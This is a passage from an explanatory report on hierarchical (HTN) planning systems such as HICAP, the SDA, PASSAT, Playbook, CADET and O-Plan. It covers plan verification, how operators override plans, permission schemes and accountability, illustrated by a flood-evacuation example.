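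Domain authors usually write general methods with blanks for the particular bus, town or school. Most verifiers first fill in every possible combination, which can make a large model unmanageable. *Tight Bounds for Lifted HTN Plan Verification and Bounded Plan Existence* (Lauer, Lin and Bercher, 2025) shows that verifying a plan directly against the general version is EXPTIME-complete, which means that in the worst case the time needed grows exponentially with the size of the problem. A fixed order of subtasks no longer makes verification easier. If every method produces at least one subtask, the problem is PSPACE-complete, which researchers believe to be easier but still hard. That condition held in 11 of the 24 fully ordered models in the 2023 competition and in 8 of the 11 partially ordered ones. These are worst-case results, and a short plan with few repeated actions may be quick to verify.

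By 2025, several kinds of working verifiers existed. Some translate the check into a logic problem for a general-purpose solver, some turn it into a new planning problem, and others adapt methods for parsing grammars. According to the summary of Roman Barták's invited talk in the HPlan Workshop's *HPlan Proceedings 2025*, a verifier can return the task tree as proof that a plan is valid, but for an invalid plan it reports only that the plan is invalid. The coordinator who combined buses and boats would not learn that a missing method was the only problem. As the next step, Barták proposed programs that correct invalid plans.

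Verifiers can also disagree about the same plan because of the two readings of a method's condition described earlier. Oates notes that a 2020 verifier based on parsing applies the stricter reading. That verifier would reject the robot's shipment through the closed loading bay, while one that follows the competition's rules would accept it. His 2026 paper gives a way to rewrite a model so that planners built for the standard form follow the stricter reading, which nobody had previously managed for partially ordered plans. A reviewer who receives a plan marked "valid" needs to know which reading the verifier used.

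### What a match establishes

A verifier checks a plan against the model, but a plan that fits the model may still not achieve its purpose. In standard HTN planning, a compound task is only a name, with no stated result. Suppose the author wrote the bus method with exactly two convoys because the town had 300 people. If the town now has 400, the method still applies, the verifier still accepts the plan, and 100 people are left behind.

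*ChatHTN* (2025), a paper on combining an HTN planner with a language model, adds a check after the steps for each compound task. The check is a primitive action that changes nothing and has the task's intended result as its condition. In the example, the condition would be that nobody is left in town, and the planner could not continue unless that was true. The paper also describes earlier work in which a program learned methods from examples. Methods learned from a single example always gave correct plans, but when methods came from several examples, they combined in unexpected ways and some of the resulting plans did not achieve the task.

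Domain authors can look for the same fault earlier. *More than a Name*, by Bercher, Höller and colleagues, discusses planning languages in which the domain author states the conditions and results of each compound task, so that a program can test whether each method delivers them. The domain author still has to think of the result that matters. If the stated result is only that everyone has left town, the check will pass even when the buses drop people at a locked school.

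The translation from doctrine into methods needs its own review, because a verifier checks plans only against the methods. For example, a manual may tell staff to use a bridge "if it is safe", and a programmer may code this as "bridge open". The verifier would then accept a plan that sends loaded buses over an open bridge that engineers have not inspected. The HICAP papers do not describe anyone outside the team comparing the system's 200 or so tasks with the doctrine publication. Such a comparison requires people who know both the doctrine and the notation, but they only need to repeat it when the doctrine or the methods change.

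Translating objectives into a fixed grammar can also expose vagueness. When the INSPECT developers had to do this for air campaign objectives, using fewer than 30 verbs, the experts decided to ban the common objective "Conduct operations" because everything in an air campaign counts as conducting operations.

A plan that faithfully follows sound doctrine can still be wrong for a particular case. Doctrine calls for a forward command element to arrive early enough to plan the main force's arrival, but in Operation Eastern Exit the danger to the evacuees was so pressing that the forces went in together. Standard procedure also has evacuees gather in the embassy before the troops deploy, but some could not get there safely, and there was no escorted transport to fetch them until later. In Operation Sharp Edge, another evacuation of the period, people gathered in several places and left from each.

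Eastern Exit therefore departed from doctrine at least twice for good reason, and a third time, with the uninspected evacuee, by oversight. A conformity check would flag all three in the same way. Finding departures is useful in a plan with hundreds of tasks, but someone who knows the situation has to decide which of them are mistakes. Valente, Blythe and colleagues make the related point that people can notice that their knowledge of a process is out of date and revise it, which the programs of 1999 could not do.

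The designers of these tools mostly accepted this limit. In the *HICAP* paper, Muñoz-Avila and colleagues call doctrine idealised and write that a commander must always adapt it by dropping irrelevant tasks, adding others and drawing on experience. They therefore treated its contents as guidelines. PASSAT's designers let users override what a template called for. INSPECT's experts asked for suggestions with reasons instead of definitive answers, so that users would keep considering alternatives.

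This reply is persuasive about who should decide, but it makes it harder for a second person to judge whether a plan follows doctrine. If a commander may change any part of the doctrine tree, a plan's agreement with the final tree proves little, and a later reader needs to know what he changed and why. The HICAP papers describe tools for editing the tree but no record of the edits. An officer who received only the finished plan could not tell whether the commander had removed an inspection deliberately or by accident.

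## How could an operator override part of a plan, and what happened to the rest?

An officer using HICAP could delete or replace any branch of the doctrine tree. Other systems let operators intervene in different ways, from giving advice that only narrowed the planner's choices to making edits that produced plans the domain model did not cover. Each system also had to handle the effects on the rest of the plan, because a change in one branch can invalidate another.

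Operators often can't say what they want until they see a plan. In a paper in the *Workshop on Mixed-Initiative Planning and Scheduling* (Ferguson, Hayes and Sullivan, 2005), Kirkpatrick, Dilkina and Havens note that some features of a problem are so specialised that modellers forget them until they see a "solution" that violates them. The coordinator of the flood evacuation may not think of the town's wheelchair users until she reads that everyone will walk down to a jetty. She therefore needs ways to intervene both before the planner starts and after it finishes.

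### Advice that narrows the planner's choices

Advice is the weakest form of control because the planner still makes every choice. Myers designed her 1996 planner to accept advice as constraints on the finished plan and on the decisions that lead to it. Her algorithm is sound and complete, which means every plan it returns satisfies the advice and it can find such a plan if one exists.

Myers (2000) explains in *Domain Metatheories* how operators phrase advice, using holiday planning as the example. The domain author first labels the model with features and roles. A feature is an attribute that distinguishes one method for a task from another, such as travel by air, land or water. A role is the part an object plays in a method, such as the carrier or the destination. With role advice, the operator tells the planner to use or avoid certain objects in a role ("Stay in 3-star ensuite hotels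 while vacationing in Scotland"). With method advice, the operator tells it to use or avoid a kind of approach ("Don't fly between cities less than 200 miles apart"). The planner turns each piece of advice into a constraint on which methods and objects it may choose.

In the evacuation, "don't use water transport to move people after dark" would be method advice, and "use buses with ramps as the vehicle for hospital patients" would be role advice. Suppose the coordinator gives the method advice, then night falls and the bridge closes. Only the boat method remains, which violates the advice. Under strict enforcement, the planner returns no plan. *Planning with Conflicting Advice* (Myers, 2000) describes a softer rule, under which the planner favors choices that fit the advice but disregards advice that creates a conflict, so here it would use the boats despite the dark.

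Which rule is better depends on why the coordinator gave the advice. If she only thought boats would be slower at night, she would want the boat plan. If the harbour master had forbidden night crossings, a plan that ignored the ban without telling her would be worse than no plan. PASSAT lets the operator drop advice, but it monitors the plan as it grows, notifies her when a step would violate the advice and adds the problem to her list of issues to resolve.

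Advice also depends on correct labels. If the domain author forgot to label the boat method "water", the planner could follow the coordinator's advice as written and still choose boats. Myers argues that mistakes in the labels do less harm than mistakes in the methods, because labels don't affect which plans are legal, but this doesn't protect an operator who relies on a prohibition.

The labels can also be used to produce plans that differ in ways an operator cares about. The domain author ranks them by measures such as cost, comfort or speed. To get two plans, the program splits each ranking into a high and a low half and directs the planner towards, say, a cheap but uncomfortable plan and a comfortable but expensive one. These preferences change only the order in which the planner tries its options, so they rule nothing out. For the flood, one plan might favour speed and the other might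 be gentler on frail passengers, giving the coordinator a real choice. Planners can also produce different plans by making random choices, but Myers notes that the differences are then hard to identify and may not be meaningful.

### The Strategy Development Assistant

The Strategy Development Assistant (SDA), from the University of Southern California, gave operators finer control than choosing between whole plans, because they could choose at each step of the breakdown. *Capturing Assumptions Underlying Planning Decisions*, by Russ and Valente, describes it as an optional helper attached to an editor for US air campaign plans. Military planners were wary of full automation. They wanted control over every element of the plan and a detailed understanding of why each objective was broken down the way it was.

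The operator selected an objective and asked the SDA for help. The SDA searched a library of templates, drawn from one expert's theory of air campaigns, for those that fit both the objective and the situation recorded in its databases. It displayed every decomposition it found, and the operator picked one, which she could later replace with another. She then added or removed objectives until the decomposition suited her, and the SDA placed the result in the plan, where she could edit it again. In an emergency, she could let the SDA decompose several levels before she made any changes.

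The SDA displayed its assumptions beside each proposed objective. In Russ and Valente's example, it recommended defending friendly sea lanes against enemy attack because the enemy had the means to damage them. It did not recommend a separate objective to defend them against attack by sea, because the enemy had no naval forces in range. An officer who knew of a submarine missing from the database could see which assumption to correct.

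The screen showed the SDA's recommendation separately from the operator's decision. A tick mark without a box showed whether the SDA recommended the objective, and a tick box beside it showed whether the objective was in the plan. A small menu set each objective to automatic or manual. In automatic mode, the box always matched the recommendation. In manual mode, only the operator could change the box, while the recommendation went on changing with the assumptions. The developers had first drawn the link between the recommendation and the box as a tiny drawbridge, raised or lowered, but decided it was too obscure.

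An operator who disagreed could therefore change an assumption and let the change carry through to the recommendations, or override a recommendation by clicking the box. For example, an evacuation plan might contain the objective "escort the buses", which rests on the assumption that crowds may block the bridge. The table shows how a series of changes affects that objective.

| What the operator does | Recommended? | In the plan? | Control |
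|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet; reports mention crowds | Yes | Yes | Automatic |
| Changes the assumption to "no crowds" | No | No | Automatic |
| Ticks the box herself | No | Yes | Manual |
| Changes the assumption back to "crowds" | Yes | Yes | Manual |
| Clears the box | Yes | No | Manual |
| Sets the menu to automatic | Yes | Yes | Automatic |

Russ and Valente preferred operators to change the assumption, because the program then had the belief behind the new plan as an input. If a later report contradicted that belief, the SDA could warn the operator and recommend restoring an objective she had left out or removing one that no longer made sense. A direct override gave the program less information, so the screen would show that the operator's choice differed from the program's, but not why. The developers still allowed direct overrides, since they were "not so arrogant as to imagine"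 that the program would always be right and thought nothing would frustrate users more than output they could not fix.

The last row of the table shows a weakness in the design, which is that setting an objective back to automatic immediately discards the operator's decision. In automatic mode, an operator can also remove an objective from the plan without looking at that objective, because an assumption corrected for one objective may support others. Russ and Valente explain the reasoning behind the interface but describe no trial with staff, so how often people made such mistakes is unknown.

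### PASSAT and plans outside the model

In PASSAT, templates are guidelines, and the operator may build a plan that no combination of templates would produce. She can drop a task that a template requires, insert one that it lacks, or override one of its conditions. The designers thought this essential in fields where nobody can write a complete and correct set of templates, such as special operations planning, their main example.

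PASSAT kept track of the consequences with an agenda of open decisions. Each entry was a task to break down, a blank to fill in, or a condition to settle. When the operator applied a template, PASSAT added the new subtasks to the agenda and checked the template's conditions, crossing off those that held and flagging those that failed. For a blank such as the landing place, it listed the values that satisfied every relevant condition. The operator could choose one of them, enter a value not on the list, or mark some values as unacceptable. PASSAT then rechecked every condition that involved the same blank.

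An operator could also tell the program to ignore a condition that failed. Myers and colleagues give three reasons why she might. She may have newer information than the program, she may know that the condition is too strict for the situation, or she may want to explore what would happen without it. If she is only exploring, somebody has to restore the condition before the plan goes out. For example, a coordinator might ignore the life-jacket condition to see how fast the boats could go, without deciding that people may travel without life jackets.

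Operators could also begin with a sketch, a partial outline that mixes large tasks with small details. For the evacuation, a coordinator might write only "move people by boat" and "register arrivals at the rowing club". The idea comes from Myers's *Abductive Completion of Plan Sketches*, and her 1997 prototype handled military crisis planning. The program first worked backwards from the sketch to the goals the operator probably had in mind, then used its methods to complete a plan containing everything in the sketch.

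That program needed a sketch with at least one legal completion. People under pressure write sketches that have none, and Myers, Jarvis and colleagues (2003), in *A Mixed-initiative Framework for Robust Plan Sketching*, extended the approach to them. The sketch might call for a method whose conditions do not hold, such as the boat method when the town has no life jackets, or it might contain an action that does not belong to any method for the task, such as "fire crew shuts off the gas". The program identified the problem and proposed repairs, and the operator chose among them. Shutting off the gas may be the most sensible action in the sketch, so a program that deleted it automatically would lose knowledge that the model lacked.

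### Calling a play

Playbook, designed by Christopher Miller and colleagues for people who command unmanned aircraft, gave the operator control over more of the plan at once. Miller's paper in the workshop volume compares the operator to a manager with capable staff. The manager keeps overall responsibility, gives instructions as detailed or as loose as she likes, and expects her staff to tell her when they cannot comply.

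Miller lists five ways to delegate. A supervisor can state a goal, prescribe a full or partial plan, rule out certain actions or states, require certain actions or states, or set a policy that ranks outcomes by value. The subordinate must carry out the first four kinds of instruction or report that it can't. A policy tells the subordinate what to favour when no instruction covers the case.

The main prototype, built with Honeywell Laboratories, planned missions for unmanned combat aircraft. A team's playbook in sport lets a coach name a play and leave the players to work out the details, and the software worked in a similar way:

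1. The operator chose one of three plays: interdiction, airfield denial, or suppression of enemy air defences.
2. For airfield denial, she marked four places on a map, namely the target, the home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point.
3. She pressed "Finish Plan", and a planner filled in the approach, the attack and the return, including which aircraft to use.

These five selections were enough for a workable plan with several aircraft, but she could also open any task and constrain it before handing it over. She could open the approach, for example, and choose between flying in formation and flying dispersed. Below that, she could limit the altitude at take-off or set the points to fly through, down to the basic behaviours that the aircraft's control software could execute. Menus offered only options feasible at that moment. She could stop at any level of detail and leave the rest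 to the planner, which either completed the plan within her constraints or reported that no plan would work, as when the target was beyond the aircraft's fuel range.

The operator could therefore override one detail of the approach without planning the attack herself. In the evacuation, the coordinator would call "evacuate the town", choose boats, set the rowing club as the landing place, and let the planner schedule the boatloads and the police around those choices. However, the operator could only choose from options already in the model. Miller wrote that an operator could in principle define a new play, but his team had not implemented this. A coordinator who wanted to combine buses and boats would have done better with PASSAT.

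The aircraft prototype covered only partial plans and required actions or states, two of the five kinds of delegation. A separate prototype covered policy and allocated battlefield communications capacity. A commander gave each type of request a value between 0 and 1, and each level of command could have its own policy. In Miller's example, one commander values a request at 0.9, and the commander above values it at 0.5 under a rule that the superior's value replaces the subordinate's. The next level up values it at 0.7 and averages the two remaining values, so the request ends at 0.6. The lowest commander's high rating has no effect on the result.

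Miller called all this work proof of concept. He had not yet tested whether it improved performance, though user studies of similar interfaces followed. He also warned that delegating to a badly trained subordinate can create more work than it saves.

### CADET finishes the plan first

The Army planner CADET took nearly the opposite approach to PASSAT's running agenda and needed almost no input from the officer until it had produced a complete plan (Kott, Budd and colleagues, 2016, *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations*). The officer entered a course of action with between 2 and 20 high-level tasks, which a commander would normally give as a sketch and a short statement. CADET expanded it into as many as 500 detailed actions, with routes, timings, supplies, expected losses and likely enemy reactions, in about 20 seconds on an ordinary laptop of the time. The officer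 then reviewed the result and reached a satisfactory version within 5 to 30 minutes. A staff of three or four working by hand typically needed two to eight hours.

CADET could also pause after about every ten new tasks to let the officer step in. Users had it pause a few times, until they knew the system and trusted its conclusions, and then let it run to the end. The developers also played down step-by-step cooperation, because it takes time and because they considered it a poorly understood complication in an already difficult problem.

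SHOP2 returns to an earlier choice when it reaches a dead end, but CADET, with a few minor exceptions, does not. If a unit cannot arrive on time, has too little ammunition or faces an enemy that is too strong, CADET completes the plan anyway and highlights the violation. Timing violations were by far the most common. The officer could accept a violation, edit the detailed plan, or change the outline and run the program again.

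Kott and colleagues defend this in two ways. First, officers could judge a violation best with the whole plan in view, and they often found ways around it using detailed knowledge the program lacked. Sometimes they were willing to take the risk, and the developers argue that good solutions often lie right at the limits when both sides are straining to win. Second, a violation often meant that the commander's outline was wrong, and CADET was not supposed to change the outline. A planner that silently avoided every violation would hide both the violations officers might resolve or accept and the evidence that the outline was wrong.

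The argument is stronger for some violations than for others. In an example from Kott and colleagues, one unit must start to seize an objective between 30 minutes and two hours before another starts to secure it. An officer might reasonably accept a gap of 20 minutes. But in the evacuation, the coordinator cannot accept a plan that requires the police unit to be in the square and on the bridge at the same moment. A highlight works well if the reviewer can tell a broken rule of thumb from a physical impossibility, which gets harder as the number of highlights in a 500-action plan grows.

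Unlike the SDA, CADET does not offer an officer a list of alternative methods for breaking down an activity. It has a single procedure for each type of activity, which gives different results in different circumstances. To get a different decomposition, she has to edit the actions, change the outline, or alter the stored procedures with a point-and-click tool meant for people who don't program. Kott and colleagues compare changing the outline to changing a figure in a spreadsheet and watching the totals update. They do not explain what happens to an officer's edits to the detailed plan when she then changes the outline and runs CADET again. If the new plan replaces the old one, she has to make her edits again, and she may not remember them all.

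### Buses to boats

One override can affect other parts of a plan, as in the flood evacuation. In the current plan, the buses wait for their police escort to finish Assemble at minute 60. The coordinator then learns that engineers are worried about the bridge and switches Transport to the boat method.

If she edits only that branch, the boats are delayed unnecessarily. The plan put Assemble before Transport because of the escort, but if the planner attached that constraint to the two tasks themselves, it remains after the buses are removed. The boats then wait until minute 60 and land people at minutes 90, 150 and 210. The edited plan finishes 15 minutes later than the bus plan, so the coordinator may well conclude that boats are slower and switch back. Without the leftover constraint, the boats would finish before the buses.

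| | Buses | Boats, only Transport edited | Boats, other branches adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| First departure | minute 60 | minute 60 | minute 20 |
| First arrival | minute 105 | minute 90 | minute 50 |
| Last arrival | minute 195 | minute 210 | minute 170 |
| Police unit free | after minute 195 | after minute 60 | after minute 60 |
| Reception staff | at the school by minute 105 | at the school by minute 105 | at the landing place by minute 50 |

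The worst failure is at the reception site. If the operator edits only Transport, 100 people land by the river at minute 90 and nobody meets them, because the staff are at the school, expecting a bus 15 minutes later. Any rule in the model that staff must open the school before the first bus arrives no longer applies, because there is no bus. The adjusted plan needs a building near the landing place, with staff ready 55 minutes earlier than the bus plan required.

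If no such building exists, the coordinator will want buses to take people from the river to the school. Three buses have just become free, but they are on the town side of a bridge she doesn't trust. She could send them across empty while the bridge is still open. No method in the model includes that step, so she would have to add it by hand.

The equipment also changes. The boats carry 100 people at a time, so 100 life jackets are enough if somebody collects them at the landing place and sends them back. Otherwise the town needs 300. Nobody has that job in the bus plan. Assemble may also need to change, since the police are gathering people in the square and the boats leave from the jetty.

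A planner can catch these problems only if the model contains the links between the branches. Suppose the top method includes a condition that people must get off where the staff will register them. PASSAT would recheck the condition when the landing place changed and put the failure on the agenda. A planner following the advice "use water transport" would look for a reception site by the river, and CADET would show the whole plan with the mismatch highlighted. If nobody wrote the condition, the boat plan would fit the model and none of these systems would flag a problem. Some hierarchical planners have stored which steps supply the conditions each step needs. This helps a program find what an edit disturbs, but only through conditions that somebody stated.

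After an override, a program that plans again from scratch may improve the plan as a whole but rearrange parts that the coordinator had already checked, or send the police to a new assembly point when they have been knocking on doors for ten minutes. Kirkpatrick and colleagues give the example of allocating airport gates. Staff want the best complete schedule in advance, but on the day they want one that copes with delayed flights and disturbs everything else as little as possible. *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared*, a 2025 paper on repairing hierarchical plans, cites Fox and colleagues (2006), who found that repairing a disrupted plan could produce a new one faster and with fewer revisions than planning again from scratch.

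Minimal change has limits, though. In the evacuation, the version that changed least finished at minute 210 with nobody at the landing place.

### How hard is it to grant a request?

Some edits are hard for a program to check even when the model is complete. *Change the Plan* (Behnke, Höller and colleagues, 2016) proved how hard various requests are. The requests came largely from experience with MAPGEN, the Mars rover planner. A scientist might ask to replace an ordinary photograph with an infrared one, or to cancel a drive because the wheels would throw dust on a rock sample.

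They first had to decide what counts as a successful change. Behnke and colleagues argue that the new plan must be one that the methods could have produced, as well as one that people can carry out. An HTN problem usually states tasks to perform and no final goal, so without the hierarchy any sequence of possible actions would count as a solution. Domain authors may also have put rules into the methods that appear nowhere else. In the evacuation, for example, people may have to register the arrivals only because the top method includes Receive.

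PASSAT's designers took the opposite view and let operators depart from the templates. The two sides disagree about what a missing method means. If an author left out a bus-and-boat method because the river police forbid it, the program should refuse the combination, but if she never thought of it, refusing delays the town by 45 minutes. The model looks the same in both cases. Behnke and colleagues do make one concession. When an operator asks to put one of two unordered actions first, they count the result as valid even though no method required that order, because refusing such a harmless request would be extremely confusing.

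Their main results compare HTN planning with classical planning, which has actions and goals but no hierarchy. "Quick" here means that time grows only polynomially with problem size.

| Request | Classical planning | HTN planning |
|---|---|---|
| Replace one action and change nothing else | Quick | NP-complete |
| Add one action | Quick | NP-complete |
| Remove one action | Quick | NP-complete |
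| Put one action before another and change nothing else | Quick | NP-complete |
| Find any plan in which one given action precedes another | PSPACE-complete | Semi-decidable |

The first three are hard because the program has to work out whether the methods could have produced the changed list, which is the verification problem again. The proof for adding an action shows this. To verify any list of actions, one can build a new model whose top task has two methods. The first produces exactly that list, so the list is a valid plan in the new model. The second produces the original top task plus one new action, "sound the siren". If an operator then asks to add the siren to the list, the answer is yes only if the original task could have produced the rest of the list, because only the second method includes a siren. A program that could always answer such requests quickly could therefore verify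 plans quickly, and probably no such program exists.

Changing the order of actions is hard for a different reason. By the usual HTN convention, a partially ordered plan is valid if at least one ordering of its actions works. The operator's change may rule out the ordering that worked, and the program must then search for another. The check would be quick if every permitted ordering had to work. The convention also means that a "valid" plan may go wrong if staff carry out its actions in an order the plan permits.

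"Semi-decidable" means that a program can find a suitable plan if there is one, but no program can always stop and report that there is none. The same is true of completing a sketch in general. Behnke and colleagues show that the problem becomes decidable when no task can contain itself at any depth, which was also the restriction on Myers's 1997 algorithm. It is then NEXPTIME-complete, so in the worst case the time needed can grow exponentially or faster.

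Operators usually want something between a single forced change and a completely new plan. Behnke and colleagues model this by asking whether the program can establish a given order with at most *k* other changes, such as adding or removing an action. This problem is also NEXPTIME-complete, but mainly because *k* may be enormous. They suggest that limiting *k* to about ten might make the problem manageable, but they leave the proof to later work.

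As with verification, these are worst cases, and the difficulty also depends on the type of edit. When the coordinator types five boat movements into the list, the program has to search for methods that explain them. If she instead selects the boat method in the tree, she supplies that explanation herself, and the program only has to check the method's conditions and find a workable order. This favours tools that let people edit the tree.

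Behnke and colleagues also showed how to translate several of these requests into questions that existing planners and verifiers could already answer, so developers would not need a special algorithm for each. In 2016, they knew of no HTN system that handled the requests on their list. For requests that may never finish, they advise designers to set a time limit and then switch to a simpler version of the problem. A timeout means only that the program has not found a plan yet, so telling the operator that her request is "impossible" would mislead her.

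## Who could authorise planning and execution, and who answered for the result?

A coordinator who has switched the evacuation from buses to boats still has to decide what her staff may do with the new plan. She may want them to work out the boatloads but not yet send anyone to the river. The Edinburgh planner O-Plan had a detailed scheme for such permissions, though little of it was implemented. HICAP, the planner for military evacuations, recorded which unit had to do each task. Neither group of designers specified who would answer for a plan that went wrong.

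### Permission by option, phase and level

Tate's 1993 workshop paper *Authority Management* divides the work among three "agents", parts of the system that each keep their own version of the plan and their own agenda of unfinished work. The task assignment agent passes on what the user wants, the planning agent works out how to do it, and the execution agent carries it out.

One agent changes another's plan by sending it a "plan patch", which contains part of a plan, the problems still open in it and the points where it joins the receiver's plan. The receiver should accept the patch only if it understands the contents and can deal with the open problems. For example, if the planner sends the boat crews a patch with no landing place, and the crews have no way to choose one, the transfer should fail before they set out.

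Permissions apply to options, phases and levels. An option, such as using buses or using boats, is an alternative plan with its own assumptions. Within each phase, the planner works down to the authorised level of detail and leaves the remaining tasks on its agenda until someone authorises a deeper level. Carrying out each phase requires separate permission. If a domain author defines only one phase and one level, there are only two yes-or-no permissions, one to plan and one to execute.

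Tate illustrates the scheme with a military evacuation of civilians from Pacifica, a fictional island. The forces mobilise, deploy, carry out the evacuation (the "employ" phase) and terminate the operation, while supply continues alongside. The phases overlap, so some units may start the evacuation before others have arrived. The levels run from choosing the type of mission, through selecting forces and destinations, to calculating individual air and sea movements. Military staff commonly store plans at two of these levels, as a concept plan or as a more detailed operation plan.

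The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior US military officers, gave a commander authority for a particular mission through a series of orders. In Tate's simplified outline of the early-1990s procedure, each order has two meanings.

| Order | Authority to plan, down to | Authority to execute |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Concept plan | None |
| Planning | Operation plan | None |
| Alert | Operation plan | Mobilise phase only |
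| Execute | Operation plan | All phases |

The Joint Chiefs could skip the planning order or go straight to a later order that granted more authority. An execute order issued alone would grant every permission at once, removing the staged approvals when time was shortest.

Tate argues for restricting planning as well as execution because news that someone is making a plan can change the situation. A government might even counter a threat by preparing a plan and publicising it. In the flood, a call to the bus company might start a rumour that sends hundreds of cars onto the bridge the buses need.

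### The four orders in the flood

The evacuation has the phases Assemble, Transport and Receive, but no phase for mobilising. If the coordinator wants to call out crews and collect life jackets without committing to anything more, somebody has to add a Prepare phase to the tree. O-Plan's planner could treat any task as a phase, but only if the author had written it into the tree. With Prepare added, the orders might run as follows.

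| Coordinator's order | Staff may plan | Staff may carry out |
|---|---|---|
| Warning, on the evening forecast | Both options, down to vehicles and landing places | Nothing |
| Planning, when engineers doubt the bridge | Boats, down to each boatload and its time | Nothing |
| Alert, when the river reaches the quay | As before | Prepare |
| Execute | As before | All phases |

Tate's scheme would also let her release the last three phases one at a time, but she couldn't just follow their order in the tree. In the adjusted boat plan, the first boats leave at minute 20 and land at minute 50. If staff need 45 minutes to open the rowing club, she has to release Receive by minute 5. If she waits until the boats leave, the staff won't be ready until minute 65, and 100 people will stand outside for 15 minutes.

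Tate does not describe a warning for someone who releases one phase without also releasing another phase that it depends on. O-Plan recorded which steps supplied the conditions that other steps needed, so its developers could have used that record to build such a warning.

He also wanted plans to include authority. His model of an action treats authority, like conditions and resources, as something an action may need or supply. For example, "Launch the boats" might need the harbour master's permission. A planner could then search for a step that supplies the permission, such as a phone call, just as it searches for one that supplies life jackets. It could also schedule the call early enough.

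### What the Edinburgh group built

The program that existed in 1993 did much less. The user could use a simple menu to tell the other two agents when to plan a named task and when to execute a plan.

By 1995, Tate and colleagues had added what they called a simple authority scheme, which displayed the current setting at the top of the menu. They had also connected a prototype graphical interface. Their example setting, "plan(all=inf), execute(all=no)", lets the planner work on all phases to any depth but doesn't yet let anyone execute any of them. Drabble and Tate show the same setting in *O-Plan* and still describe fuller support as an intention. The example covers all phases at once, so it doesn't establish that the program could limit one phase to a shallower level than another.

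In 1997, Tate was still describing a simple menu in *Multi-agent Planning via Mutually Constraining the Space of Behaviour*, but by then he also had the idea of limiting the kinds of problem the planner could handle and the kinds of constraint it could change. For example, the coordinator might let the planner change departure times but not the landing place. This fills a gap in the earlier scheme, which controlled how deep the planner could go but not what it could change.

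The project ended in 1999, according to *O-Plan* (2014), a poster from Tate's institute, AIAI. In 1995, Tate and colleagues wrote that Optimum-AIV, a system for assembling and testing spacecraft, was in use for Ariane launcher preparations and drew on O-Plan's way of representing plans. They did not mention any working use of O-Plan's authority scheme.

### Which unit has to do each task

HICAP's developers built two trees from the same military doctrine. The first contained tasks, and the second showed the usual command structure of a joint task force, the body from several armed services that carries out an evacuation. They then linked tasks to the units responsible for them. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues describe this mapping as many-to-one, so a unit can have several tasks but each task has only one unit.

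When a user selected a task, HICAP highlighted the unit responsible. The user could change the assignment, check by eye that every task had a unit, and record which tasks were complete. This part of the program was for tracking the work of dozens of people. For Operation Eastern Exit, it would have shown that no unit was assigned to inspect evacuees.

Assigning one unit to each task lets everyone know whom to ask, but it also affects how an author breaks tasks down. At the jetty, the police control the crowd while the boat crews help people aboard, so an author would have to split "load the boats" into two tasks to give each a single unit.

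The links did not show whether a unit could do everything assigned to it. In the bus plan, HICAP would have listed the police unit for both gathering people and escorting the convoy, but would not have detected that the two overlap, because its tasks had no durations. In 1999, the developers still planned to add durations and a module for detecting resource conflicts.

### Authority, responsibility and accountability

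Authority is permission to decide or act, responsibility is the duty to carry out a task, and accountability is the obligation to explain an outcome and accept its consequences. The coordinator has authority to launch the boats, and the crews are responsible for sailing them. If a boat sinks because someone overloaded it, the coordinator, the crew and whoever entered its capacity as 20 seats in the model may all have to account for the sinking.

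People can hold authority, responsibility or accountability without holding the others. American military evacuations take place under an ambassador's authority, but the military carries them out. In Eastern Exit, no unit was responsible for inspecting the evacuees, but the commanders still had to explain the weapon on board. Failing to assign a task may even increase a commander's accountability, since assigning tasks is part of her job.

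O-Plan's scheme dealt with authority, and HICAP's links dealt with responsibility. Accountability is harder to put into software because people usually settle it afterwards, once they know which part of the plan failed.

Suppose 100 people land at night beside a locked rowing club and several need hospital treatment. The boat plan satisfied the model and the program gave no warning, because the method did not require people to get off where the staff are. Four people or groups could have prevented this.

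| Who | What they could have done | What they might say in their defence |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator, who approved the plan | Asked who would meet the boats | The program presented the plan as complete |
| Staff who reviewed it | Compared Transport with Receive | She had asked them to check only the sailing times |
| Author of the methods | Written the missing condition | When she wrote them, buses were the only option |
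| Developers of the planner | Made it list everything an override might disturb | They had told the county that it checks only stated conditions |

Each defence would be reasonable if true, but the failure would still have happened. How much weight each deserves depends partly on who could see and change what. The Andalusian fire directors never saw SIADEX's methods, so they could hardly have answered for a condition in one, but the specialists who wrote the methods could have. Because the Army limited who could change shared procedures in the Command Post of the Future, fewer people would have to explain a faulty one.

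An inquiry should also examine the authorities that chose the tool. If the county bought a planning system and cut the staff who used to plan by hand, the coordinator's approval was only the last of several decisions that led to the locked door.

### A record of who chose

An inquiry has to separate a person's choices from the program's. The Strategy Development Assistant's automatic or manual setting did part of this by showing which objectives an operator had taken over, though not why. O-Plan's menu showed what the user had authorised but not who had authorised it or when, so with several officers sharing a terminal, it couldn't show who had released a phase.

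Responsibility for each decision is harder to assign in HICAP because the program ranked the cases and the user picked one. If she picked the top-ranked case for gathering evacuees at the embassy and hostile forces were waiting on the road, an investigator would want to see the ranking, her answers to the program's questions and the cases she passed over.

A HICAP user could revise an answer later, which changed the ranking of cases but not the plan. If she answered that there were no hostile forces, chose the embassy, and an hour later changed the answer to "uncertain", the program would rank another case first, but the plan would still send everyone to the embassy. An investigator who saw only the final screen might conclude that she had ignored the program's suggestion, when she had followed it. Finding this out would require a dated record of each answer and choice, which Muñoz-Avila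 and colleagues do not describe.

Planning researchers kept such records for a different reason. Tate mentions earlier Edinburgh work on "decision graphs", which recorded the decisions made during planning so that a program could tell how much of a plan to redo after a failure. The same record would help an investigator, who also needs to know which later choices depended on the one that failed.

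Pentagon instructions that took effect on 8 September 2026 require software teams to record the AI models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test code, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Developers remain fully accountable for code that AI writes or modifies, and a person must approve AI-generated changes to functions that affect safety or security. The rules cover software development, so they would apply to a military planning system's code but not to the plans it produces. If an AI model wrote the system's planning methods as code, the development team would presumably have to answer for them.

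### What military rules require of commanders

Command responsibility has a narrower legal meaning than the phrase suggests. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, a commander can be guilty of crimes committed by forces under her control if she knew or should have known about them and did not take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. The United States has not joined the court, and the rule covers crimes, not planning errors such as a badly scheduled evacuation. Still, the "should have known" standard makes her guilt depend on what she was in a position to find out, which is also the central question about plans.

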